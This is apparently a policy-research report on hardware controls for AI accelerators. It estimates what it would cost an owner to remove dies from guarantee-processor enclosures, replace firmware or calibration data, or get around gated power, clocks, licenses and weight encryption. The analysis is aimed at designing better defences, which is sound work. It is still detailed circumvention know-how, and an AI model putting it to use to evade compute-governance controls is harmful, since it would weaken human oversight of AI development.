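Workshops that recover memory could profit at a yield that would ruin a GPU converter. If buying, packaging and smuggling each stack cost $1,000, a workshop selling stacks at $4,000 would break even if one in four survived. The trade provides little evidence about reusing compute dies, because the workshops keep the memory and discard the processor. If SemiAnalysis was right about the weak solder in 2025, at least some of the packages were also unusually easy to take apart, whereas a manufacturer that wanted to keep its dies together would make them hard to separate.

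An attacker who wants an accelerator's computing power would normally keep the package whole, unless it also contained a security chip. A guarantee processor inside the package could not stop an unsecured die from running, but it would force the attacker to take the package apart, which breaks many memory stacks, instead of moving it whole, which factories have automated.

Moving a photonic package can damage its electrical connections or its optical ones. The electrical connections resemble those of other chips, so the GPU trade gives some indication of how well they would survive. The optical connections have to stay aligned or be remade, and none of these businesses handles fibers. If 90% of packages survived electrically and 60% optically, and the two kinds of damage were independent, 54% would work. The 60% is invented, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

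A die can also survive removal and fail later. *Silicon Dating* (2020), a paper on detecting used chips, says that recycled components, which sellers salvage from old boards and pass off as new, make up 80 to 90% of counterfeit electronics. These components typically pass functional tests but fail soon after installation. They fail because of age, however, and an accelerator taken from its enclosure after a few months would have little wear. A test on the day of the move would still miss any hidden damage from the move, so the share of dies that pass is an upper limit on the share that will last.

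### The cost of a working accelerator

Suppose that someone wants n working accelerators on new boards. Let V be the value of each die, r the cost of removing it, y the yield (the fraction of dies that still work), b the cost of building each new board and F the one-time cost of designing it. Getting one working die uses up 1/y dies on average, so each working accelerator costs

C = (V + r)/y + b + F/n

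As an illustration, suppose a die is worth $20,000, removing it costs $300, and 90% of dies survive removal. Suppose also that each die needs a new $3,000 board, and that the $2 million cost of designing the board is spread over 10,000 reused dies. Each working die on its new board then costs about $25,760, or 29% more than the die was worth. Of the extra $5,760, the new board accounts for $3,000, broken dies for about $2,260, removal for $300 and design for $200.

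The next table varies the yield and the number of units and leaves the other values alone.

| Yield | Cost each for 100 units | Cost each for 1,000 units | Cost each for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $43,510 | $25,510 | $23,710 |
| 90% | $45,560 | $27,560 | $25,760 |
| 70% | $52,000 | $34,000 | $32,200 |
| 50% | $63,600 | $45,600 | $43,800 |
| 30% | $90,670 | $72,670 | $70,870 |

Above about a thousand units, the cost of designing a new board hardly matters, and the economics depend almost entirely on yield. Below a few hundred units, the design cost can exceed the value of the dies. Removal is therefore cheapest per die for large operations, which are the ones regulators most want to stop. Small operations may also avoid the design cost if a third party already sells a suitable board.

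The real prices support some of these assumptions better than others. A board at $142 is far below the assumed $3,000, but it serves a gaming GPU, and a data-center accelerator needs more power and much faster connections to its neighbors. The assumed removal cost of $300 may be too low. Replacing it with $2,800, the most that the larger Shenzhen firm charges for a complete repair, raises the total to about $28,530, or 43% above V. The percentage premium is smaller for more expensive dies. Traders told Reuters in 2025 that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs cost more than 3 million yuan in China, or roughly $50,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. If V is $50,000 and the other original values stay the same, the premium falls to 18%.

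The formula treats a salvaged die as equal to a new one. If a new accelerator lasted four years and a salvaged one only two, the new one would cost $5,000 per year of service and the salvaged one about $12,900. Failure that early would discourage reuse more than any other cost in the base case.

Buyers have accepted larger premiums than 29%. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* that banned systems with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs were selling in China for about twice their original cost, as much as $1.1 million. If an attacker would also pay double, removal of 10,000 units is worthwhile at any yield above about 55%. At a yield of 90%, it is worthwhile for as few as 140 units. The comparison is loose because Blackwell buyers got complete machines that had never been taken apart.

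With the original values, a cluster the size of DeepSeek's, with 2,048 working accelerators, would require about 2,280 removed dies and add about $13 million to the cost of about $41 million in hardware. A factory with the throughput reported for December 2023 could process that many gaming GPUs in under three weeks. A large company or a state could afford the extra cost. The main uncertainty is the enclosure, since none of the real cases involved one. If opening it ruined enough dies to lower the overall yield to 60%, the premium at 10,000 units would rise from 29% to 85%, still below the premium Blackwell buyers were paying.

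### A rare photonic die

Nearly every term in the formula is worse for the attacker if the die is a photonic accelerator that has sold in small numbers and that no third-party board supports. The attacker has to design the board, including its lasers and converters, and spread the cost over however many dies they can find. They also have to reattach fibers and recalibrate each die.

Suppose the die is again worth $20,000, but removal, fibers and calibration cost $2,000, the yield is 50%, each board costs $10,000 and the design costs $10 million. These numbers are guesses, chosen to be unfavorable to the attacker but plausible. For 200 units, each working accelerator costs $104,000, more than five times the value of the die. The design accounts for nearly half of that cost. For 10,000 units, each working accelerator costs $55,000, or 2.75 times the value of the die.

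Much of this protection comes from the lack of compatible boards, which would end if the product became popular. Boards for the RTX 4090 are cheap because so many people own the GPU, and a photonic accelerator that sold as well would attract board makers too.

The slowness of current photonic processors is a stronger defense. It takes about 60 Lightmatter processors to match one H200, so at $10,000 per board, an attacker would spend about $600,000 on boards, even if the dies were free and none broke. In July 2025, a server with eight B200s typically sold for less than that in China.

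## Gating power, clocks, reset and laser light

The most direct way to tie an unsecured die to a guarantee processor is to have the processor gate the die's power, clock, reset signal and, for a photonic die, laser light. These all come from outside the die, so controlling them requires no change to it. The wiring often exists already. For example, a specification for plug-in modules from SNIA, a storage-industry association, has separate lines for enabling the main power, supplying a reference clock, resetting the module and reducing its power use.

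### What each control can do

An accelerator's core typically runs at about a volt or less, so regulators beside it convert the server's higher-voltage supply. A guarantee processor could read the current and voltage from these regulators and switch them off. The die would stop almost at once. A 700-watt accelerator at 0.8 volts draws 875 amperes, and if the board's capacitors hold 10 millifarads, they run out of charge in about 9 microseconds:

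t = CV/I = (0.01 × 0.8)/875 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶ seconds

Restarting takes far longer, because the accelerator's memory loses its contents and the owner has to reload the model.

Power readings also give a rough upper limit on how much computation a chip has done. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 700 watts, that is about 2.8 trillion operations per joule, or 10¹⁹ per kilowatt-hour. The limit needs some margin because a chip does more operations per joule at a lower voltage and clock speed. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without physical modification, and mention an existing flexHEG prototype that relies on them.

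Slowing a digital die through its power supply is harder than stopping it, because the clock has to drop along with the voltage or the logic makes errors. Nvidia's GPUs have a circuit that lowers the clock. According to NVIDIA's *nvmlClocksEventReasons*, a page of its software documentation, an external power-brake signal can cut the core clocks by a factor of two or more. *PowerEdge*, a Dell support article, covers H100 servers that perform poorly because this brake is active, so outside throttling works on current hardware, but a brake that engages by mistake is a nuisance to honest owners. The brake is designed to manage power, not to withstand physical tampering by the owner. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for defending AI systems against the most capable attackers, notes that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks.

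Intel's reference manual for its Xeon processors with programmable accelerators describes a more gradual control. A signal requests a 50% cut in power, and if the accelerator does not reduce its power enough, the system may reset it. A guarantee processor could do the same with an untrusted die, because it can measure whether power has fallen.

The clock is a better throttle. Most digital dies receive a reference signal, often at 100 megahertz, and multiply it internally to a gigahertz or more. A guarantee processor that supplies the reference can count its cycles and slow the die by lowering the frequency, within the range the multiplier tolerates. Stopping the reference may not stop the die, because some dies can keep running on an internal oscillator. A die such as HERMES, which receives its high-frequency clock from outside, would stop within a few cycles. Registers and on-chip memory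 keep their contents while the clock is stopped, so the die can resume where it left off, although separate memory chips still need regular refreshing.

Reset is an on-or-off control that holds the die's digital logic in its starting state while the signal is active. It therefore suits a check at startup, when the guarantee processor can confirm that the license is valid, the enclosure is intact and the firmware is genuine. Using reset later stops the logic within microseconds but discards the work in progress. A purely optical die may have no logic to reset.

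For a photonic die, the guarantee processor could measure the light with a photodetector and cut it off by turning off the laser or closing an optical switch. Fast switches act in well under a microsecond, but a laser that has been off needs time for its temperature and wavelength to settle. Dimming the light makes the results less accurate without slowing the calculations. If the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise, halving the light raises the relative noise by about 41% (a factor of √2). The owner could recover the lost accuracy by running each calculation twice and averaging the results, but this would reduce useful output.

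Petrie and colleagues suggest two non-destructive controls, blocking communications and throttling power. Blocking communications is more selective, because an accelerator cut off from its neighbors can still finish a local job and keep the contents of its memory but cannot take part in a large training run, whereas a power limit slows permitted and forbidden work equally.

These controls need to act within microseconds only when someone is breaking into the enclosure. They can take much longer to enforce a limit on training. If 16,000 H100s ran at full speed for an hour before their guarantee processors reacted, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or 0.1% of the 10²⁶ that Petrie and Aarne use as an example limit.

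### Licenses that expire

Any of these controls can enforce a license that has to be renewed. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, the license is a signed message stating the oldest version of the rules that the guarantee processor may run. If the license expires, or the installed rules are too old, the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator. Owners can deliver licenses by any channel, so the accelerator needs no internet connection. Where leaks are a concern, Petrie and colleagues suggest data diodes, which carry data in only one direction.

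*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explains that approval is made to expire because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location with no internet connection. An accelerator with an expiring license stops when no renewal arrives, so one stolen in its unopened enclosure works only until its current license runs out.

The guarantee processor can measure the license period with a battery-backed clock or by counting cycles. Counting cycles needs no battery, but it lets owners hoard running time. An owner who left accelerators idle for two months of a three-month license would have two months of running time in reserve, which a regulator could not cancel. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

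Short licenses let new rules take effect sooner, but they make more work for owners and leave less time to repair a broken connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests a period of days, compared with three months in the flexHEG example. Owners also risk a regulator refusing to issue more licenses or attaching unreasonable rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a permanent, irrevocable fallback that throttles the accelerator. If someone found a security flaw in the fallback version, the regulator could not fix it without the owners' cooperation.

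Owners can adopt licenses without a regulator requiring them. The overview by Petrie and colleagues describes binding commitments, which are rules that an owner accepts voluntarily, that the owner cannot remove for a set period, and that others can verify are in force. A company could use one to promise its competitors that it will pause some kind of training, provided that the hardware can enforce the pause.

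If a die is unsecured, the guarantee processor has to handle all of the licensing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead describes security blocks on the die that store a usage allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid license, and falls by one with every operation until it runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a cheaper version that existing chips could run after a firmware update, perhaps within a year. It would not work on an unsecured die because it requires firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure non-volatile memory.

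### After the enclosure is open

If someone moves the die to another board, the license stays behind with the guarantee processor. Power, a clock and a reset signal carry no secret, so by the argument from identical inputs the die will run on any board that supplies them, including one that doesn't check for a license. Gating does not add to the cost of the new board, which would need regulators, a clock source and a reset circuit anyway.

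*A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2025) explains why better board engineering does not solve this. Cryptography can protect a connection only if the components at both ends can perform it. Two processors can authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic, but a voltage regulator or a simple logic circuit can do neither. The guarantee processor can therefore check that a license is genuine, but it cannot cryptographically ensure that its decision reaches the die.

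Their analysis assumes that signals inside a chip are safe from someone who can tamper only with the board. They justify this by the higher cost of attacking a chip. The features an attacker must alter are a hundred to a million times larger on a board, the tools are much cheaper, and a board has at most thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. They accept that the assumption fails against states, which can attack chips directly, but argue that forcing an attacker to do so is still worthwhile. After reviewing more than fifty real and proposed board-level attacks, they conclude that standard cryptographic design, carefully implemented, would have prevented most of them. This finding is encouraging for accelerators with a root of trust, but gating an unsecured die falls among the remaining cases, for which they recommend tamper detection. They warn that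 researchers have published few measurements of how well it works against realistic attacks.

An attacker who gets through the enclosure may not need to move the die. The original board already has everything the die requires, so the attacker only has to override the guarantee processor's control over it. This would avoid the broken dies, new boards and design cost that made up most of the 29% premium in the earlier example. Removing the die may therefore be the more expensive attack, one an owner would choose only if the enclosure's response had ruined the board or if the guarantee processor was hard to separate from the supplies.

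A manufacturer could move the gate into the accelerator's package, so that an attacker would have to take the package apart to separate the two. Switching the main supply there would waste a lot of power. Even a switch with a resistance of only 0.1 milliohms would dissipate about 77 watts when carrying 875 amperes, or 11% of what the accelerator uses. Gating the clock or reset inside the package would waste almost no power, but it would still require a new package design.

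### The price of unusual voltages and lasers

A manufacturer might instead require unusual voltages, but this would do little to make the supplies hard to obtain. Ordinary converters provided the control voltages of up to 10 volts in Meyer and colleagues' photonic system, and standard parts can supply much higher voltages.

The number of voltages matters more. Each interferometer in a photonic mesh usually has two adjustable phases, each set by its own voltage. If a precise converter costs $2 per channel, which is a rough guess, the converters for an eight-channel mesh with 28 interferometers and 56 voltages cost $112. A 128-channel mesh has 8,128 interferometers and 16,256 voltages, so its converters cost about $32,500, more than the $20,000 assumed earlier for the die. But 16,256 voltages would also need more contacts than most packages have, so the manufacturer would probably put the converters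 on a control die inside the package, and they would move with the optics.

Lasers with several precise wavelengths are specialized, but an industry group, the CW-WDM MSA, published specifications in 2021 for sources with 8, 16 and 32 wavelengths. The laser makers Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric were among its founding members. Someone who could not buy such a source could combine single-wavelength telecommunications lasers. Sixteen at an assumed $500 each would cost $8,000. In the earlier photonic example, that would raise the cost of each of 10,000 reused accelerators by about 15%, from $55,000 to $63,000, if the price of the board did not already include a laser. Lasers with nonstandard wavelengths would cost more, but the manufacturer would also have to buy them for every legitimate unit.

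Even this small obstacle disappears if the laser is inside the enclosure, because anyone who opens the enclosure gets both the laser and the die. The obstacle remains only if the laser is elsewhere, such as in a guarded source that feeds many accelerators through fibers, or if the enclosure destroys the laser when someone opens it.

### Lockout chips and server security chips

The Nintendo Entertainment System, sold in North America from 1985, had a lockout chip that controlled the processor's reset. A matching chip in each licensed cartridge ran the same program in step with it, and the two chips compared results. If the results differed, the console's chip reset the processor about once a second, so the game could not run.

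Nintendo wanted to keep out games it had not licensed, so the lockout chip had to resist publishers, who could put anything in a cartridge but could not alter the consoles in customers' homes. Some publishers still defeated it. Atari Games made a compatible chip after its lawyers obtained a copy of the chip's program from the US Copyright Office on a false pretext, according to a federal appeals court's 1992 decision in *Atari Games v. Nintendo*. Others sold cartridges that disabled the chip electrically. The chip was not designed to resist console owners, who could disable it with one small modification. The processor worked without the chip, and Nintendo used the same processor without one in its Japanese console and in a redesigned model of 1993.

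Microsoft eventually put the equivalent checks inside the processor. According to Harrison and colleagues, attackers repeatedly broke the first two generations of Xbox by tampering with the board, mostly by exploiting mistakes in design and implementation. The third generation, the Xbox One, has its root of trust on the main chip, and its designers assumed that a signal from any other component might be false. Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful board-level attack on it when they published.

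Some servers have a security chip that also controls reset. Google's Titan can hold a server's main processor in reset until it has checked the firmware the processor is about to load, and Microsoft's Project Cerberus serves a similar purpose. These chips are meant to protect against firmware tampering by remote attackers, malicious insiders or people in the supply chain. They do not have to stop anyone from using the processor elsewhere, and the same commercial processors run on boards without such a chip. The server's owner installed the security chip and wants it to work, but a guarantee processor may have to work against the owner, who has physical possession of the accelerator and can tamper with it for as long as the enclosure allows.

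## Withholding firmware and calibration data

Power, clocks and reset signals are easy to replace because they contain no secret. Most accelerators also need data before they can do useful work, and a manufacturer can try to keep that data secret. Digital dies need firmware, and analog and photonic dies usually need calibration data too. If the guarantee processor controlled the only available copy of this data, a die removed from the board might be unable to do useful work even with replacement power, clocks and reset signals.

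### Releasing firmware at startup

A memory chip inside the enclosure would store the encrypted firmware, and the guarantee processor would hold the key. Once its startup checks passed, the guarantee processor would decrypt the firmware and send it to the die, which would keep it in memory that loses its contents without power. In a variant that Petrie and Aarne discuss, the key comes from the enclosure, so breaking the enclosure leaves the firmware permanently encrypted.

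An unsecured die has no key to decrypt firmware, so the firmware has to cross the board in readable form. The enclosure protects that short stretch of wiring, but it has to do so on every board, because all dies of a design use the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne themselves object that a sophisticated adversary would need to acquire the firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

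A leak by an employee is probably more likely than a successful break-in. A cryptographic key can spend its whole life inside hardware that never reveals it, but engineers have to read firmware to write and debug it, and factories run it to test each die before anyone seals the enclosure. If N people can copy the firmware, and each independently has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak within t years is

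1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ

With 200 people and a probability of 0.1%, the chance is 18% in one year and 63% in five.

The manufacturer cannot undo a leak by releasing a new version, because an unsecured die cannot reject old firmware. A leaked copy, bugs included, keeps working for as long as the dies do. Giving each customer a different version would not help, since any die could run any version. Withholding also fails if the firmware is already public, as Tenstorrent's is, or if the manufacturer has sold the same die with its firmware and without an enclosure.

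### The FPGA precedent

Makers of electronic products faced a similar problem with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic users can configure. A file called a bitstream determines how an FPGA behaves, and most FPGAs load it from a separate memory chip every time they start. According to *A survey on security features in modern FPGAs*, anyone who obtains a readable bitstream can use it in any FPGA with the same characteristics. A competitor could copy the file, buy the same FPGA and sell a clone of the product.

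Cheaper FPGAs could not decrypt their bitstreams as high-end ones could, so manufacturers offered an external security chip for them. Analog Devices' *Xilinx® FPGA IFF Copy Protection with 1-Wire® SHA-1 Secure Memories* describes how it works. At startup, the FPGA sends the security chip a random number. Both chips compute a hash (a short digest that is very hard to reverse) from that number, a secret key and the security chip's serial number. If the results match, the FPGA starts normally. The controller for this exchange occupies about 5% of a small FPGA. Each product needs its own security chip, so the design's owner can also limit how many units a contract manufacturer builds.

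The check is part of the bitstream, so anyone who can edit the bitstream can remove the check. The bitstream also has to contain the secret. Analog Devices suggests giving each security chip its own key, so that extracting one key exposes only one unit. But the FPGA then needs the master secret from which all the keys derive, and every copy of the bitstream contains it.

The scheme therefore depended on the undocumented format of bitstreams. Analog Devices calls reverse-engineering a bitstream to remove the check "a prohibitively difficult task", but Xilinx, which made the FPGAs, warns in its own application note that the design "might be vulnerable to security attacks on the configuration bitstream". In the 2007 Xilinx paper *Trusted Design in FPGAs*, Trimberger knew of no report that anyone had reverse-engineered a bitstream, but considered it risky for security-conscious users to rely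 on the "tedium and complexity" of doing so.

The format later became partly public. *Patching FPGAs* (2024) describes changing existing designs with the help of Project X-Ray, a public database of the format that one Xilinx family uses. The database has gaps, but it covers the most important elements, and the researchers could alter a design without a complete description. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reverse-engineering hardware, warns that claims of complete recovery often rest on very small tests, in one case a 3-bit adder. Obscurity protected these products for years and still offers some protection, but that protection weakened even though the chips already in use did not change.

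In 2001, Xilinx introduced FPGAs with the decryption key and circuit on the chip, a change roughly like going from an unsecured die to one with part of a root of trust. *SoK* notes that researchers have often broken or circumvented such protections. Those breaks could also matter for the guarantee processor, because Petrie and colleagues suggest building it from FPGAs, whose configuration outsiders can audit.

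Trimberger describes another method that needs no key. The owner loads the bitstream once, in a secure facility, and never turns off the power, so the only copy in the field is inside the FPGA. An accelerator could use the same method if a battery inside the enclosure kept its firmware memory powered. Removing the die would then erase the firmware, and the board would hold no copy to steal. This would require a die whose firmware memory has its own power supply, and a unit whose battery failed would have to go back to the factory. The method would not protect copies held by the manufacturer.

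Withholding firmware protects an accelerator less than the comparison with FPGAs suggests. A product pirate wanted one particular design, but someone who removes an accelerator from its board wants the hardware and can use any firmware that makes it multiply matrices. The external security chip never stopped anyone from taking an FPGA off its board and loading a different design, and FPGA makers supply the tools for creating one. Accelerator makers generally don't supply tools for writing firmware, so the remaining obstacle is writing it without them.

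### Writing replacement firmware

AI coding agents have made this kind of work take less labor, but the published results do not show how much less. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. But the agents had the complete source code, which they translated file by file, and a test suite with a million assertions that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Someone trying to replace secret firmware would not have the source code or a test suite like this.

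Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark is closer to that situation. Agents have to recreate an entire program without its source code. They can run the original, observe its output and read its documentation, and they pass only if their version matches the original on every test, including tests they have not seen. Epoch AI reports that agents have recreated several programs that they did not appear to have memorized.

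All 25 of the benchmark's targets are command-line programs, such as compression tools and interpreters, which an agent can easily run many times. Guessing at firmware is riskier because firmware has to keep voltages within safe limits, start the memory and handle faults, and a wrong guess may hang or damage the die. The owner of a sealed accelerator can see its results but not the signals that start it. But someone with thousands of dies can sacrifice some of them in experiments, and replacement firmware needs only the functions that the new owner's models use.

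The manufacturer's compiler and driver, which customers usually need, may also help an attacker because they contain information about the commands that the accelerator accepts. Trimberger mentions that in the 1990s, a company called NeoCAD reverse-engineered the software that generates Xilinx's bitstreams rather than the bitstreams themselves.

If a copy of the original firmware has leaked, the new owner can run it on an unsecured die without understanding it. The manufacturer could add a check for the guarantee processor, as in the FPGA scheme. The new owner would then have to change the firmware without its source code, since firmware ships as machine code, as DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, notes. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents understand such programs, and firmware is one of five categories in Vals AI's *SRE Bench*. Its 19 programs average about 16,900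 lines, and experts wrote them privately so that agents could not have seen them in training. A check inside firmware would delay the new owner, but the delay will shrink as agents get better at these tasks.

The earlier cost formula can be used to estimate how much withholding firmware would add to the cost of reusing removed dies. If writing replacement firmware took ten engineers two years, at $300,000 per engineer per year, it would cost $6 million. Spread over 10,000 removed dies, that adds $600 to the cost of each working accelerator, which was $25,760 in the first example. Spread over 100 dies, it adds $60,000, more than the $45,560 that each accelerator cost at that scale. If AI agents reduced the cost of the work by 90%, these additions would fall to $60 and $6,000. Cheaper programming would therefore greatly help small operations but make little difference to large ones, which could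 afford the work anyway.

### What calibration data contain

Calibration data avoid the main weakness of firmware because they differ from die to die. Someone who steals one file can use one die.

For a photonic mesh, the file describes how each phase shifter responds to voltage. A heater's effect on the light is roughly proportional to its electrical power, so the phase is about

θ = θ₀ + kV²/R

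where V is the voltage, R is the heater's resistance, k is the strength of the effect and θ₀ is the phase at zero voltage. *Spatially resolving amplitude and phase of light with a reconfigurable photonic integrated circuit* (2022) describes the relation between voltage and phase as the most crucial unknown in calibrating a mesh. Each shifter also has an offset that is random but fixed. The researchers measured how the resistance of every heater changed with voltage as well.

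A 64-by-64 mesh in a common layout has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 interferometers with two phases each, or 4,032 phases in total. A calibration file that stores two four-byte numbers per phase would be about 32 kilobytes.

Without the file, the mesh applies the wrong matrix. If the offsets are equally likely to have any value, the average error is π/2, a quarter of a cycle. *Addressing the programming challenges of practical interferometric mesh based optical processors* (2023) reports that an error of only 0.18π on the phase shifters lowers a processor's accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits by about 25%. In an interferometer that should split its light evenly, an error of that size sends 77% of the light to one output and 23% to the other.

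In an analog memory array, the converters need correction. A converter's reading is approximately a gain multiplied by the current, plus an offset, so two known inputs are enough to find both numbers. If every column in the 64 grids of IBM's HERMES chip had its own converter, the chip would need 32,768 such numbers. The cells also change with time. In phase-change memory, conductance falls roughly according to

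G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where ν is often about 0.05. At that rate, a cell loses 28% of its conductance between one hour and 30 days after programming. One correction factor per column can cancel the average loss, but not the differences between cells.

The guarantee processor can use calibration data without sending them to the die. For a photonic mesh, it could calculate the necessary voltages itself and output only those. Anyone monitoring the wires would then not see the calibration data directly, though someone who knew the model's weights and could read the voltages might infer them.

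However, the manufacturer may have a complete set of files, which would take up only about 320 megabytes for 10,000 of these meshes. An employee who copied them all would do as much damage as one who leaked firmware. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by deleting its copy of each file after loading it into the guarantee processor. It would lose little, because it could measure the die again if the data were lost.

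### Measuring the die again

A new owner can measure the die too. Calibrating a single interferometer is routine laboratory work, which consists of changing the voltage and recording how much light comes out. In a mesh, light from other interferometers gets in the way. If the main beam has amplitude A, and stray light of amplitude B enters the other input with a relative phase of Δ, the power at one output is

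P = A² sin²(θ/2) + B² cos²(θ/2) + AB sin θ cos Δ

A peak should mark θ = π, but the last term shifts it by up to 2 arctan(B/A). Stray light with 8% of the main beam's power can therefore cause an error of about 0.18π. Averaging over a full cycle of Δ removes the term but makes calibration slower and more complicated, according to *Addressing the programming challenges of practical interferometric mesh based optical processors*.

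This calibration method would probably still be fast enough for someone with thousands of dies. If each measurement takes one millisecond and each phase requires 20 values of Δ at each of 20 voltages, calibrating a 64-by-64 mesh one phase at a time would take 27 minutes. Ten test benches could calibrate 10,000 meshes in 19 days. Elmas and colleagues list other difficulties, including drift and heat that leaks between neighboring phase shifters, which might make several rounds necessary. Even ten rounds would take about six months. Their calibration method needs fewer measurements and would probably be faster.

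Some photonic processors don't need a calibration file. In a self-configuring mesh, detectors show whether each interferometer is sending light to the right place, and a feedback circuit adjusts the voltage until it does, so nobody needs to know θ₀. Elmas and colleagues also cite a processor that uses on-chip feedback to correct phase errors while it runs. Withholding the calibration file becomes less effective as a die includes more of this equipment.

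Training can also replace some calibration. An owner can run examples through the hardware, measure the errors and adjust the settings to compensate for the unknown offsets, though this takes time on each die. Hardware-aware training, which Meyer and colleagues used, instead prepares a network for a typical level of error. This makes precise calibration less important, but a network that tolerates small errors will not tolerate completely random phases. A new owner would probably combine the two by roughly calibrating each die and using a network that tolerates the remaining errors.

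A manufacturer could make recalibration harder, but not impossible, by leaving out internal detectors and test paths. Researchers have calibrated a rectangular mesh with external photodetectors alone, according to Elmas and colleagues. Leaving these parts out would also make production more expensive, since the manufacturer has to calibrate every die it sells.

Dies drift, so their calibration data has to be updated. If the product includes a routine for recalibrating itself, that routine is ordinary software, and one leaked copy would help someone recalibrate any die. The manufacturer could instead supply new calibration data every few weeks, which would work like an expiring license for honest owners. But the manufacturer would need fresh measurements from every die in use, and someone with a removed die could still take those measurements themselves.

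### Locks made from analog settings

Some researchers have tried to turn analog settings into a lock, usually to stop a factory from building extra chips and selling them without permission. The designer adds circuits that let an amplifier or converter work properly only with the right key, and supplies the key after manufacture. In some designs, the key sets bias voltages or the effective widths of transistors. Others come closer to withholding calibration data. *Leveraging Layout-based Effects for Locking Analog ICs* (2022) cites a design in which the same transistors unlock and calibrate the chip.

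*Attack of the Genes* (2020) presents an automated search that it describes as "capable of breaking all known analog logic locking techniques". The search found keys closer to the correct ones than the best earlier attacks had. The paper also says that analog chips are easier targets than digital ones because they have fewer transistors, larger features and fewer connections. Larger features make it easier to image a chip and reconstruct its design. According to *SoK*, most published work on such reconstruction covers processes between 180 and 28 nanometers, and only four papers deal with 22 nanometers or below. Many analog and photonic chips fall within that range, while leading digital accelerators are made on much smaller processes.

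A more basic weakness of analog locks is that a nearly correct key often gives a nearly correct result. A lock with ten settings of 64 levels each has about 10¹⁸ combinations. If only the exact combination worked, trying them all at one per millisecond would take 37 million years. But if each setting improves the output as it gets closer to the right value, a searcher can tune the settings one at a time. One pass through all ten takes 640 measurements, or less than a second. Settings that affect one another need more passes, but still far fewer than 10¹⁸ measurements. The searcher also doesn't have to find the original key, since any settings that give good performance will do.

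Researchers later tried to make the right settings harder to predict. The 2022 paper and *Utilizing Layout Effects for Analog Logic Locking* (2024) use layout effects, which are small changes in a transistor's behavior that depend on what surrounds it on the die. This could help against someone who has only the design and has to simulate it, but it probably helps less against someone who can test real dies. MixLock, which the 2022 paper cites, instead locks the digital part of a chip that mixes analog and digital circuits. A nearly correct key can then produce useless numbers, which give less information to someone searching for the right key, although researchers have broken many digital locks as well.

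None of these methods can protect an existing unsecured die, because they require extra circuits on the die. They also address a different threat, which is a dishonest factory making extra chips. Those chips have never received a key, whereas an accelerator removed from its board has already used one. If the die stores the key permanently, the key moves with it to the new board. To prevent reuse, the guarantee processor would have to supply the settings every time the accelerator starts. Without decryption circuits on the die, it would have to send them unencrypted.

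### Secret data and tedious data

For the purposes of removal and reuse, data are secret if someone with the die and unlimited time could not work them out. Calibration data are not secret in this sense because someone with the die can measure them, although doing so is tedious. The original firmware can be secret, but a new owner does not need it if a replacement works. If a circuit on the die checked for a random key, that key would be secret and have no substitute, but an unsecured die has no such circuit.

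The next table compares what each obstacle might add to the cost of a working accelerator. All the costs are assumptions.

| Way around the obstacle | Assumed cost | Added cost each for 100 units | Added cost each for 1,000 units | Added cost each for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the firmware from an insider | $2 million once | $20,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Writing new firmware without agents | $6 million once | $60,000 | $6,000 | $600 |
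| Writing new firmware with agents | $600,000 once | $6,000 | $600 | $60 |
| Calibrating by hand | $1,000 per die | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Calibrating with an automatic routine | $500,000 once, then $50 per die | $5,050 | $550 | $100 |

Only the cost of calibrating by hand stays the same per die at every scale. If each die took one engineer a day, 10,000 dies would occupy 40 engineers for a year. A large operation would develop an automatic routine, which pays for itself after about 530 dies. Even without one, calibrating a die by hand would cost $1,000, only 4% of the $25,760 that each accelerator cost in the first example.

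Withholding data also creates a risk for honest owners. If the manufacturer goes out of business, an accelerator that relies on it for firmware or calibration data may stop working after its next repair, or when the data go out of date. Customers might reasonably ask the manufacturer to leave a copy of the data with a third party, but more people could then leak it.

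## Encrypting weights before they are loaded

Someone with a removed die can write new firmware and measure new calibration data, but they can't produce a secret model's weights this way, because those come from a long and expensive training run. Most dies also lose the weights when the power goes off. If the weights can reach an accelerator only through its guarantee processor, the person with the removed die will not get them.

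AI developers already encrypt weights to protect them from thieves and from the companies whose hardware they rent. The same encryption would make a die removed from its board less useful to someone who needed the protected model, but many uses of an accelerator do not require that model.

### The path from storage to the die

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes the usual method for running a model on someone else's hardware without revealing the weights.

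1. The developer encrypts the weights. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can use it without the key.
2. A key server holds the key.
3. The program that will run the model starts in a trusted execution environment and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that identifies the program and includes the public key.
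4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the program.
5. The program decrypts the weights and loads the model.

A guarantee processor could take the program's place in this scheme. The key server could then also require a current license and an intact enclosure before releasing the key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when someone needs to load the weights.

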